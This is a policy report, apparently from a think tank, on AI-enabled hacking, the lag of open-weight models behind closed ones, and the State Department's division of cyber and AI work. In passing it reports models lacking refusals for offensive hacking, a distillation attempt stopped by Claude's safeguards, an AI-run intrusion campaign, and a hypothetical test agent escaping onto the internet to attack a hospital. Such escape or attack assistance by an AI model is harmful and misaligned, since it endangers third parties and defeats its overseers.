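Anthropic could cut off all the users it caught. No company has this control over open-weight models, because anyone can download them, run them on private computers and remove their safeguards. The best open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models, which people can use only through the companies that own them.

The research group Epoch AI measured this gap for hacking skills in October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reached a similar result with slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of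 2025.

Iran, North Korea and Russia have none of the world's leading AI labs, so this gap is roughly how long they have to wait to get a capability without anyone's permission. They would still need computers powerful enough to run the models and people who know how to use them, but they would not need to train a leading model, steal one or hide from the company that made it.

The delay before downloadable models catch up with the leading ones offers less protection as the leading models improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had turned off their safeguards for the test. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. If the delay stays at six or seven months, downloadable models could break into the same network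 by about mid-2027.

Open models are already useful to attackers. When developers fix a security flaw, the fix can become public before users receive the update, which leaves them exposed. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A state intelligence service could easily afford that, and so could many criminals.

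These models also do little to prevent misuse. The nonprofit SaferAI found that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) took their warning to mean that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from adversaries.

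That may be right about abilities that have already spread, but many hostile users still rented foreign servers, made fake accounts and bought access from resellers to reach the closed models, which suggests that they value a lead of several months. Safeguards on those models can also work. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to harvest hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up because of the safeguards and turned to weaker targets, including another American company's top model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this copying contributed to GLM-5.3's score, but slowing it might keep the gap from shrinking further.

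### How far to trust the evidence

A company's threat reports cover only the activity it has noticed on its own systems, so they cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. An earlier Anthropic dataset covered 832 accounts, about two-thirds of which had used AI to write malware. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned that more skilled attackers may avoid such monitoring by using open models or other providers. The reports could therefore miss the most capable states and overrepresent careless ones.

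Anthropic also has an interest in how people read its findings. It was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the September report, as WDBO noted. The report presents Anthropic's newest models as the best protected, and its accusations against Chinese labs support the company's case for tighter controls on competitors. But the company also admitted, against its own interest, that Claude had helped build surveillance systems and missile software. Those admissions are easier to believe than its judgments about how much difference AI made, since nobody can check how a hacking campaign would have gone without AI.

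Anthropic's September report only partly supports CyberScoop's summary that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. Anthropic describes criminals and a lone activist running campaigns that would once have needed a team. But it also says that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the worst breaches.

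Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw little evidence in September that attackers were commonly using AI to create attacks on previously unknown flaws. Old flaws still worked well enough that most attackers had no reason to look for new ones. In October there was a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models &amp; cyber risks?*, treated the surge as a reason to reconsider the danger of open models. The surge makes Sanabria's finding less reassuring, but the disclosure of a flaw doesn't show that anyone has exploited it, and defenders also use AI to find flaws.

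Government accusations have different weaknesses. Officials may have intercepted messages or human sources that no company has, but they seldom publish this evidence, and they have policies to defend. The advisory on copying said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. The best-supported cases combine different kinds of evidence. Hunt.io found the attackers' own servers, and both a private firm and the government confirmed the Taiwan attack. By this standard, it is well established that hackers have used AI agents in real intrusions, but not that China had a role in the Taiwan attack or that AI has made Iranian or North Korean hackers much more dangerous to the United States.

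### Which cases diplomacy could affect

Diplomacy is most likely to work against operations that depend on people or companies in countries that want something from the United States or its allies. North Korean workers often live abroad and need foreign banks, and Russian buyers need suppliers. Hackers and people who copy AI models rent servers and accounts, some of them in friendly countries. Most of the accounts in one network that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Diplomacy is much less likely to change what an intelligence service does in wartime or to recover a model that people have already downloaded.

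| Case | What diplomats could try | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean remote workers | Ask host countries to expel workers and block payments | Substantial where governments cooperate, but probably small in China and Russia |
| Russian purchases through middlemen | Help European governments trace shipments, and press Hong Kong and Chinese suppliers | Moderate, since buyers can find new routes |
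| Copying of American models | Bargain with Beijing and ask allies to close down reseller networks | Moderate, because the companies want foreign customers but China denies the practice |
| Future Chinese open-weight models | Seek safety testing before release, including through US-China talks on AI | Uncertain, and it depends on whether Beijing also sees a danger |
| Chinese espionage with AI | Accuse and penalize those responsible together with allies | Small, because the intelligence is valuable and past penalties changed little |
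| Russian espionage against Ukraine and its supporters | Share warnings and help partners protect themselves | Small effect on Russia's aims, but useful to the targets |
| Iranian hacking and targeting research | Include cyberattacks in any settlement of the war | Small during the fighting, possibly larger afterward |
| The Yemeni rocket group | Press other countries to stop the supply of parts | Little effect on software it already has, some on hardware |
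| Models already downloaded | Nothing that would recall them | None |

The Stryker breach belongs with the other Iranian cases, whether or not its hackers used AI. A ceasefire that covered cyberattacks might discourage another such breach if Tehran controls Handala. For the espionage cases, helping allies find and remove intruders sooner is a more realistic goal. That depends more on getting AI companies, security agencies and foreign governments to share what they know quickly than on persuading Moscow or Beijing to stop.

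## Who leads on AI and cyber policy

When hackers use AI to break into a government network, the attack is both a cyber incident and a hostile use of AI. Congress made the head of CDP the State Department's principal official on cyberspace, but DiNanno has given ET the lead on AI threats and at least a share of the lead on cyber threats. ET's claim is stronger on AI, because Congress did not mention AI when it listed the duties of CDP's head. ET's mandate on cyber threats covers work that the law assigns to CDP's head.

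### What the Cyber Diplomacy Act assigns to CDP

Congress passed the Cyber Diplomacy Act in December 2022 as part of the State Department authorization attached to the annual defense bill. The act wrote CDP into permanent law under a Senate-confirmed head with the rank of ambassador. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title lists twenty duties for that person, starting with serving as "the principal cyberspace policy official" in the department's senior management and advising the Secretary on cyberspace and digital issues.

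Several other items describe work that ET or another part of the department now does:

| Duty of CDP's head under the law | Who does the work now |
|---|---|
| Lead the department's cyber diplomacy, in coordination with other bureaus | CDP, with ET leading "alongside" it on national security threats |
| Represent the Secretary in government-wide efforts to "deter and counter cyber adversaries" | Apparently ET, which supports the President's cyber strategy |
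| Coordinate with foreign governments on responses to serious cyber incidents | Mainly ET, which took over CDP's threat management office |
| Help other countries improve their cyber capacity | ET and an aid team in CDP |
| Lead talks with other governments on cybercrime | The narcotics and law enforcement bureau, as before |
| Promote human rights online | Staff of the under secretary for public diplomacy |

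The cybercrime row shows that the department did not follow the list strictly even before ET existed. Congress contributed to the confusion by making the head of the law enforcement bureau responsible, in the same statute, for international crime, including "new and emerging forms" of it. ET has no comparable statutory provision.

The most important overlap is the duty to deter adversaries. CDP's first head, Nathaniel Fick, took firm positions with Chinese officials over intrusions into American infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026). By law, Cassady should now have that role, but most of the diplomats who would prepare for such talks work for Vu.

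The act also lets the Secretary hire up to 25 cyber specialists for CDP outside the normal civil service hiring rules. The Secretary presumably cannot use this power to fill posts in ET, although ET has most of the security work.

### Shaheen's questions and Cassady's answers

Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, raised the conflict in written questions to Cassady for his April 2026 confirmation hearing. She quoted the law's language on the principal cyber official and on deterring adversaries, and noted that ET had absorbed much of CDP's talent. She asked whether he would ensure that CDP's mission "adheres to its congressional mandate". Cassady replied in one sentence that he would, mostly repeating her wording.

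Her second question was how CDP would keep its leadership on both cyber issues and emerging technologies, within the department and among other agencies. Cassady answered only the part about technology. His promise to keep leading on quantum technology came in this answer and also covered biotechnology, including work with allies on pharmaceutical supply chains. He did not mention deterrence or ET. When Risch asked separately about Chinese and Russian cyber threats, Cassady promised to "support and enhance" cooperation with allies, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee record, but did not claim to lead it.

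Taken literally, Cassady's first answer commits him to duties that ET has largely taken over. The second suggests that he expected to run a technology bureau. Nominees rarely disagree openly with the department they hope to join, so his silence about ET is weak evidence of what he thinks of the split.

The Senate confirmed Cassady in August 2026 by 51 votes to 47. Every Republican who voted was in favor and every Democrat was against, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). But the single vote covered more than 70 nominees, so it was not a judgment on Cassady or on the division of CDP. The package included six assistant secretaries of state, none of them for ET, though one was for political-military affairs, which is in the same group of bureaus.

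### Whether Rubio could move the work without a new law

Rubio probably acted lawfully when he created the bureau and moved staff into it, but it is more doubtful that he acted lawfully when he gave it duties.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains in *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) that agency heads can often create offices and reassign functions that Congress has given to them, but cannot override a law that specifies who must perform a function. The analysis, published ten days after Rubio announced his plan, covers the general rules and does not discuss CDP.

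Creating ET fits within these rules. In 1980 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, upheld a new office that the health secretary had created using general powers to manage the department and delegate work. The Secretary of State has similar powers.

Moving CDP's staff was probably lawful too, because the Cyber Diplomacy Act does not specify which offices CDP must contain or how many people it must employ. Congress protected CDP's existence and its ambassador's post, but left most of its internal organization to the Secretary. Politico Pro's *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* was therefore only half right when it concluded that, because of the act, later administrations could not reorganize the bureau or phase it out.

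The duties are harder to reassign because the law names the official who holds them. Rubio's best argument is that the Secretary may exercise any authority the law gives to any official in the department, and may delegate the department's functions. The act also requires CDP's head to perform the duties "the Secretary of State shall prescribe". On this reading, the Secretary can divide the twenty duties among other officials.

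However, both general powers have exceptions. The first applies "except as provided in this section", and that section also contains CDP's duties. The second applies unless a law specifies otherwise. A separate 1998 reorganization power, in the U.S. Code's *Reorganization authority* provision, also does not let the Secretary change a statute that defines a bureau's or officer's functions.

Two court cases in the Congressional Research Service analysis support the stricter reading. In *United States v. Giordano*, the law allowed the Attorney General or a specially designated assistant attorney general to seek wiretap orders. The Attorney General had let an executive assistant do it, which the Supreme Court ruled the law did not permit. In *Halverson v. Slater*, Congress had allowed the transportation secretary to delegate certain duties to the Coast Guard. An appeals court held that the secretary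 could not delegate those duties to a different part of the department.

Neither case settles the question for ET. CDP's duties mostly involve advice, coordination and diplomacy, and a court might allow more flexibility with these than with wiretaps. CDP's head is also legally required to work with other bureaus, so ET can clearly do some cyber work. The safest reading is that ET may do much of the work on cyber threats, but CDP's head must remain the principal cyber official and represent the Secretary on deterring adversaries. DiNanno's statement that ET leads "alongside" CDP could fit this reading, but only if it means CDP keeps the overall lead.

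The department was more careful about other officials whose roles are set by law. In its 2025 notice to Congress, it said the head of sanctions coordination would still report to the Secretary "for statutory functions" and to an under secretary on daily matters. It included no similar provision in the lines that transferred CDP's security offices to ET.

The law allows CDP's head to report to an under secretary. At least 15 days before such a change, the Secretary must consult the two foreign affairs committees and give them a report that justifies the change and explains how it will help CDP's head carry out the security, economic and human rights parts of the job. Congress therefore expected that CDP might move, but that its head would keep all three parts of the job. The notice referred to a separate attachment on CDP's move, presumably meant to meet the law's requirements.

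CDP has kept some formal security powers. In November 2025, months after the reorganization took effect, Rubio gave its ambassador delegated authority over submarine cables, technology supply chains and the protection of Americans' data from foreign threats, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, *Delegation of Authority; Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2025). An earlier order, the State Department's *Delegation of Authority Cyberspace and Digital Policy*, had also covered cables and supply chains. DiNanno uses undersea cables as an example of ET's work, but CDP's head holds the delegated power to approve them.

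### Who could enforce the law

A court may never decide the issue. To sue, someone generally has to show that the change harmed them personally, which a think tank that dislikes the split would struggle to do. The Congressional Research Service suggests this requirement is one reason courts have seldom tested reorganization powers.

The administration could also argue that Congress cannot dictate who conducts diplomacy for the President. Justice Department lawyers have at times claimed that the President has exclusive authority over diplomatic relations. In 2015 the Supreme Court declined to endorse a claim that broad, but it ruled that Congress could not make the State Department contradict the President on recognizing foreign states.

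That leaves Congress to enforce its own law through hearings, spending bills or new legislation. In April 2025, before Rubio announced the plan, Democrat Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced the *Defending American Diplomacy Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have blocked any reorganization of the department without a specific law, but Rubio's reorganization went ahead without one. By contrast, George H.W. Bush's administration sought legal authority to reorganize the department, and Congress refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of the State Department*.

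### The House bill to put ET into law

H.R. 5247 would give ET its own legal basis. Self, one of the bureau's main supporters in Congress, introduced it on 10 September 2025. The bill covers all the security bureaus and would rename DiNanno's post under secretary for international security affairs.

Three sections of the bill as introduced deal specifically with ET. Section 412 would authorize an assistant secretary for emerging threats, who would be the department's principal official on the subject and advise the Secretary. The assistant secretary would try to reduce threats from military uses of AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and would lead diplomacy on emerging threats in the polar regions, in space and under the sea.

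Section 413 would require the Secretary to establish the bureau. The bureau's subjects would include lethal autonomous weapons, engineered bioweapons, military cyber operations and "emerging uses of artificial intelligence". The under secretary would decide what the bureau does about them. Section 414 would authorize the necessary funds for fiscal 2026 and 2027 without specifying an amount.

The bill only partly matches ET's present offices. Its provisions on space, AI and quantum technology fit the offices for space security and disruptive technology. The undersea provisions cover some of the critical infrastructure office's work, but the bill omits power and water systems. It also omits threat assessment. It would add autonomous weapons and bioweapons, which officials left out when they described the bureau in March 2026.

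Cyber is the largest gap. Section 413 covers only military operations in cyberspace, and section 412 does not mention cyberspace. The bill as introduced would also leave CDP's legal duties unchanged. If it passed in that form, critics could argue that Congress had considered ET's duties and chosen not to give it the general lead on cyber threats. ET's Office of Cybersecurity might then be harder to defend.

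The bill would create a new dispute over quantum technology. Section 412 would have ET's head lead diplomatic policy on quantum science, including cryptography, sensors and computing, but Cassady promised the Senate that CDP would keep leading in this field.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill, 28 to 19, in September 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by June 2026. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

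H.R. 5247 might have a better chance of passing as part of a larger bill. AFSA's *Congress* notes that lawmakers have not passed a stand-alone State Department authorization since 2002 and have recently attached such measures to the defense bill. H.R. 5247 was probably part of a package from the start, since its text begins at "Title IV" and draws its funding from a "section 141" that is not in the bill.

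President Trump does not need the bill to nominate an assistant secretary for ET. Existing law allows 24 assistant secretaries and lets the President choose the bureau for most of them when he nominates them, so he would need only one vacancy. The bill's main advantage for ET is permanence.

### How the government divides work on AI

AI policy involves many agencies, and ET leads on only one part of it:

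| Task | Who leads | What ET can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| International AI standards | CDP, with other agencies and industry | Advice on security |
| Foreign AI regulation | CDP | Little, unless a rule affects security |
| Hostile use of AI by foreign states and terrorists | ET, for diplomacy | Warnings, joint statements and proposals for penalties |
| Defense of civilian networks in the United States | CISA, with the companies and agencies that run them | Contacts with foreign governments |
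| Electronic intelligence on foreign hackers | National Security Agency | Requests to share evidence with allies |
| Export controls on AI chips | Commerce Department | Help persuading allies to adopt similar controls |
| Testing of AI models for security risks | Commerce Department | Use of the results in talks with other governments |

CDP mostly tries to influence which technology and rules other countries adopt. Cassady told senators that CDP was increasing American representation in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. CDP also works with the American National Standards Institute, a private organization that represents the United States in two other major standards bodies, and sends the institute's experts abroad. Standards bodies write technical specifications that companies in many countries follow, so a government that helps write them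 can give its own industry an advantage.

CDP also lobbies against foreign rules that the administration considers harmful. David McCormick, a Republican senator, asked Cassady about the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. Cassady promised both to press the EU not to overregulate American companies and to encourage other countries to follow the lighter American approach.

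ET handles foreign adversaries' misuse of the technology. Security Today described the bureau's focus as technology that adversaries use for espionage or military advantage. This distinction works for most tasks. CDP handles a dispute over the paperwork that the EU requires from an AI company, while ET handles a case in which a Russian intelligence service uses AI to hide malware.

The distinction is less useful for AI security standards. If an international body drafted a standard for protecting AI models from theft, CDP would handle it as a technical standard. But DiNanno has told ET to promote American AI security as the international "gold standard", so both bureaus could reasonably expect to lead the American delegation.

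The Commerce Department holds some of the strongest powers. Its export controls can stop a company from selling advanced chips to China, which neither ET nor CDP can do. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs these controls at Commerce, told a House committee that "very few" of Nvidia's H200 AI chips had gone to China and Hong Kong, Matishak reported. In April, Cassady had declined to take a position on such sales. At the State Department, the arms control and nonproliferation bureau has four offices for export controls and related work, so ET isn't the department's main office on chips.

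Commerce also has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for risks such as helping users hack. ET needs this kind of technical evidence because its leaders are diplomats. A warning to allies about a dangerous foreign model would be more persuasive if it included test results.

When agencies disagree, the White House has to settle the matter. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, is the President's principal adviser on cyber issues, according to the White House's *U.S. Senate Confirms Sean Cairncross as the National Cyber Director* (2025). The Cyber Diplomacy Act requires CDP's head, not ET's, to coordinate with Cairncross's office on the diplomatic side of cyber strategy. If Vu attends those meetings in Cassady's place, ET will be leading in practice, whatever Congress intended.

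### Why ET is not an AI regulator

On the same day in March 2026, the White House opposed new AI regulators in its AI policy framework and the State Department notified Congress of ET's creation. The two decisions could look contradictory.

They are compatible because regulation means making binding rules for companies and enforcing them. A regulator might require an AI developer to test a model before release, inspect its records or fine it for breaking the rules. ET can do none of this. If foreign hackers misused an American model, ET could ask the developer for information and warn other governments, but it could not order the company to change or withdraw the model.

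H.R. 5247 would not change this. It would have ET's head advise the Secretary, work to reduce threats and lead diplomacy, without any power to make rules for private companies. ET could still affect companies indirectly, for example by persuading allied governments to impose security requirements that American developers would have to meet abroad.

### Cases that do not fit one bureau

The legal conflict affects the response to AI incidents such as the Chinese campaign that used Claude to run most of an intrusion. Because the campaign was a serious cyber incident, the law requires CDP's head to coordinate a response with foreign governments. But it was also the kind of hostile AI use for which DiNanno gave ET the lead. The department could avoid a dispute by having ET prepare the response and Cassady present it to other governments and agencies. That would respect the law and use ET's staff,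 but Vu's bureau would have to do much of the work for an official who reports to a different under secretary.

The copying of American AI models is less clearly a cyber problem. CDP could treat it as a dispute over technology and intellectual property, while ET could treat it as a security threat because the copies may lack safeguards. Commerce would decide whether export controls apply. Which bureau leads could affect what the United States asks of Beijing, since CDP has more reason to seek protection for American companies and ET has more reason to seek limits on dangerous capabilities.

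Safety testing for Chinese open-weight models would be even harder to assign, because Commerce has the testers, CDP works on international standards, ET handles misuse, and the East Asian bureau manages relations with China. If the United States wanted to propose joint testing in talks with Beijing, the President or Rubio would probably have to name one negotiator before the talks began.

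## The bureau's money, staff and record

ET has a small budget for its broad mandate. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress for $3.839 million to run the bureau, about 11 percent less than the estimated $4.297 million for the year before. Both figures come from the State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification*, which explains the department's annual request.

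ET's budget line understates its resources because it leaves out the salaries of its American employees. The department pays all its American employees from a central account of about $3.5 billion. ET's own line covers running costs such as travel, conferences and contractors.

The decrease may also be mostly an accounting effect. In a footnote to the table, the department attributes decreases between the two years to a change of baseline, from its own request for 2026 to the larger amount that Congress enacted. The department divided the 2026 money among its activities using assumptions from an earlier stopgap budget, so the figure for ET isn't exactly what Congress provided. In the text, it describes the $3.8 million as enough "to sustain current operations".

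The footnote does not explain why some bureaus did better than others. CDP's line stayed at $5.382 million, and the arms control and nonproliferation bureau's rose slightly. ET still did better than its budget category as a whole, which includes CDP and about thirty other offices and fell by 19 percent. The counterterrorism bureau's line, in another category, fell by 21 percent.

### Comparing the money before and after the reorganization

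ET has no funding figure for fiscal 2025 because its offices were still part of other bureaus for most of that year. Determining whether the reorganization cut the money for this kind of work therefore requires comparing the affected bureaus' combined funding before and after it. In 2025 these bureaus were CDP and two arms control bureaus that have since merged. Only one of the two gave an office to ET, but the comparison has to include both because their money can't be separated after the merger.

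| Running costs, in millions of dollars | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDP | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability | 13.1 | – | – |
| International Security and Nonproliferation | 16.9 | – | – |
| Arms Control and Nonproliferation (merged) | – | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| ET | – | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| **Total for these bureaus** | **36.8** | **28.1** | **27.7** |
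| New executive office for the T family | – | 11.2 | 19.0 |
| **Total with the executive office** | **36.8** | **39.3** | **46.7** |

Running costs fell by $8.7 million, or 24 percent, between 2025 and 2026 excluding the executive office, but rose by $2.4 million, or 7 percent, including it.

An executive office handles administration for a group of bureaus, including budgets, personnel and office space. The merged arms control bureau started with $11.6 million less than its two predecessors had received, and the new executive office started with $11.2 million. The similar amounts suggest that the department mostly moved administrative money from the arms control bureaus to the shared office. If so, the drop in the merged bureau's budget overstates the actual cut.

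The higher total has the opposite fault, because the executive office also serves bureaus that are not in the table. Adding two of them, political-military affairs and counterterrorism, gives $62.7 million in 2025 and $58.9 million in 2026, a 6 percent decrease. This is probably the fairest of the three comparisons, though still rough. Some of the counterterrorism bureau's money may have gone to the office for hostage affairs, which had no line of its own until 2026, and CDP now belongs to the economic family, which has its own new executive office.

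These totals don't show whether the department's capacity fell, because they leave out salaries. A bureau could lose half its diplomats without much change in its running costs. Most of the increase for 2027 is for construction, with the executive office receiving $7.8 million to provide more secure rooms for handling highly classified intelligence. ET could benefit as much as any bureau in the family, since its work on attribution depends on secret evidence, but the rooms would not add to its staff.

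### What ET might cost in full

Running costs leave out much of what CDP spends. GAO reported that CDP received about $24 million in fiscal 2024 and had 108 positions, but its running costs for 2025 were only $6.8 million. Salaries presumably account for most of the gap. If ET's total funding and staff were in the same proportion to its running costs, it would have cost about $15 million in 2026 and had nearly 70 positions, somewhat fewer than the 80 once planned for CSET.

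This is only a guess at the scale. The same method would give CDP 85 posts in 2026, which seems high for a bureau that had just lost its security division. Still, the guess shows that comparing ET's $3.8 million with CSET's planned $20.8 million, which evidently included salaries, would make ET look much smaller than it is.

The figure for ET's running costs also leaves out aid money. DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that the bureaus and offices under him expected to manage almost $9 billion in foreign assistance from fiscal 2025, and that their combined annual budget was $9.1 billion. ET's running costs are about one two-thousandth of that budget, though the comparison is not quite fair because the total includes large military aid and counternarcotics programs that ET was never meant to run. ET did inherit CDP's office for training foreign partners, but DiNanno did not say how much of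 the aid ET controls. The aid budget matters far more for that training than the running costs do. CDP's ten-day mission to the Costa Rican refinery cost up to $500,000, so eight missions at that price would use up ET's entire budget for running costs.

The request also funds penalties on adversaries through the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs, which would get $11.8 million to expand the selection of sanctions targets and carry out the sanctions. That is three times ET's running costs. The larger sum makes sense because preparing sanctions that will survive a legal challenge takes many investigators and lawyers.

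### The 2025 cuts and the new posts

The department cut 1,680 positions in the year it created ET. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) attributes the reduction to layoffs and a deferred resignation program, in which employees agreed to leave in return for some months of pay. The department also took on about 400 people to continue work from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the administration dismantled.

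Of the lost positions, 1,506 were in the Civil Service and 174 in the Foreign Service. Losing civil servants matters to a technical bureau like ET because they often remember why a negotiation failed five years ago and know whom to call in another country's cyber agency. Foreign Service officers usually change jobs every two or three years, while a civil servant can spend a whole career on one subject. Across the department, the number of civil servants fell by 12 percent between September 2024 and October 2025, compared with less than 2 percent for the Foreign Service.

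The Congressional Research Service's totals do not break down the losses by bureau, so they do not show how many people left the offices that became ET. In a CyberScoop opinion article in the summer of 2025, critics accused the department of gutting its cyber staff. The cuts may have hit the teams that stayed in CDP harder than those that moved, or the reverse.

The 2027 request would add back some staff. It includes $9.2 million for 32 new Civil Service posts, split among ET, the under secretary's office, the political-military bureau and possibly other offices. The department does not say how many posts each would get.

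Each post costs about $287,500, including whatever the department counts besides salary. If ET got a third of the posts, it would gain ten or eleven people at a cost of about $3 million, nearly as much as all its running costs. The money would appear in the central salary account, so ET could grow considerably even in a year when its own budget line fell by 11 percent. If it got only two or three posts, it would stay about the same size.

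These posts may also be ET's best chance to hire people with technical backgrounds, which its three named leaders appear to lack. In 2025 the department applied a government-wide freeze on civilian hiring with few exceptions, so managers could fill jobs mainly by moving existing employees. CDP holds the special authority to hire cyber specialists outside the usual rules.

### What Congress has provided

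Congress had not passed a full-year budget for the department when fiscal 2027 began. The House passed its version, H.R. 8595, on 15 July 2026. President Trump signed a stopgap law on 2 September that keeps agencies running at roughly their 2026 levels until 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's October update listed a full-year law, another stopgap or a shutdown as the possibilities after that date.

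House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculated that the House bill, as it stood in the spring, would provide $9.8 billion for Diplomatic Programs, the account that funds ET, or $394 million more than the administration requested. The version that passed the House would provide $4 billion for salaries and other personnel costs, about 8 percent more than requested, but it does not specify how many posts the money should support.

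A larger account makes ET less likely to lose money because of a department-wide shortfall, but it does not guarantee ET any funding, since the same account pays for more than 40 bureaus and offices and over 250 embassies and other posts. For now, the stopgap law could delay hiring for the 32 new positions. Such laws generally fund existing work and restrict new activities, so the department may have to wait for a full-year budget before it can fill them all.

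### Who speaks for the bureau

ET had neither a Senate-confirmed leader nor a nominee in June 2026, when AFSA's list of senior appointments had a name for the top post in each of the other four bureaus in the T family. Vu, who is filling in, is a career diplomat, while only 4 of the 41 appointees and nominees on the list were career officials. This background could help ET within the department, because Vu's colleagues run the embassies and regional desks that the bureau depends on. But a career official who is filling in can be moved at short notice, and a foreign government may hesitate to begin a long negotiation with someone who could be gone in six months. A Senate-confirmed assistant secretary would also have to answer senators' questions about how ET shares its work with CDP, as Cassady did.

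### What ET has done under its own name

DiNanno's March testimony is the main official account of the bureau's work. In it, he credits ET with one completed action, the inspection of China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and lets certain members, including the United States, inspect each other's stations, so the inspectors did not need China's permission.

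DiNanno presented the inspection as an example of ET's work on space, probably because polar stations are useful for controlling satellites and downloading their data. Many satellites circle the Earth from pole to pole, and an antenna in Antarctica can contact such a satellite on far more of its orbits than one near the equator can. The same equipment can serve scientists or an army, so it helps to inspect it up close. DiNanno did not tell senators what the inspectors found, so nobody outside the government can judge whether the inspection uncovered a problem or only showed China that the United States was paying attention. ET inherited this work from the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, whose portfolio included polar security by 2020.

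He reported more results from the other bureaus he oversees. The arms control and nonproliferation bureau had issued more than 100 formal requests to foreign governments to stop shipments that could help build illicit missiles. The counterterrorism bureau had helped designate 15 more organizations as terrorist groups, and the political-military bureau had cut a list of restricted arms exports from more than 125 items to 87. For ET, he mostly described duties, saying that it "leads", "encourages" and "uses diplomatic tools". He did not name a country it had persuaded or an adversary it had penalized.

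Some of this difference is natural, because the other bureaus run long-established programs that produce numbers every year, while ET was eight months old and its main job is persuasion. If a government quietly decides not to let China build a satellite ground station, the diplomats who persuaded it have good reason not to publicize their role. Even so, DiNanno was trying to show senators that his new bureau was worth having, and he would probably have used a stronger example if he had one he could discuss publicly.

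DiNanno gave no example of ET deterring or penalizing a threat to an undersea cable. One would be a coastal state agreeing to board a ship suspected of dragging its anchor across a cable, or a joint warning to the ship's owner. On cybersecurity, he did not name an operation, a joint accusation or a set of sanctions. His statement dates from the day after the launch, so it does not cover what the bureau has done since.

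Vu has represented ET at public events in Munich in February and at the Space Symposium in April 2026. At the symposium, she was scheduled to join a roundtable of space leaders on 12 April and a twenty-minute one-on-one session on 14 April. Such appearances help a new bureau explain itself to companies and allied officials, but they are not evidence that it has changed anyone's behavior.

Much of a bureau's work also reaches the public through the Treasury, foreign ministers or embassies, so ET could be busy even if few public records mention it.

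### The warning about copied AI models

In a diplomatic cable dated 24 April 2026, a month after ET's launch, the State Department ordered a worldwide campaign against what it called the theft of American AI by Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Satter (2026), who saw the cable for Reuters, reported that the cable was meant to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork" for possible further action by the US government.

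In the cable, the State Department told staff at embassies and consulates around the world to raise the subject with foreign officials, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The replies that diplomats send back help Washington judge which governments might join a later step, such as a joint statement or a ban on using certain models in government offices.

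Either ET or CDP could handle this subject. The reporting attributes the order to the department as a whole, and no role for ET is documented. The cable therefore shows that the State Department was using diplomacy against this threat in the spring of 2026, but it doesn't show that the creation of ET played any part.

### The AI dialogue with China

The year's most important AI diplomacy was between Trump and Xi Jinping. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents. The White House announced that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

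The US and China used different names for their dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two presidents had agreed on the new term, but China's State Council, the country's cabinet, still wrote "AI Dialogue" in its English text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which otherwise match almost word for word. The naming could matter if officials have to decide whether an incident involving a simple system is covered, since "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people.

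Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, referred to the next "round". This suggests that officials had already met. The quoted passages commit the two sides only to exchanging views and setting up the channel. They do not limit either country's AI systems or name an agency or official to run the talks.

The channel is probably the more useful half of the agreement. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out onto the internet and breaks into a Chinese hospital network. Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and might well conclude that US intelligence was responsible. With a working channel, Washington could report within hours that no one in the government had ordered the intrusion, identify the servers involved and confirm that the company had shut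 the agent down. Beijing could check some of this against its own records before deciding how to respond.

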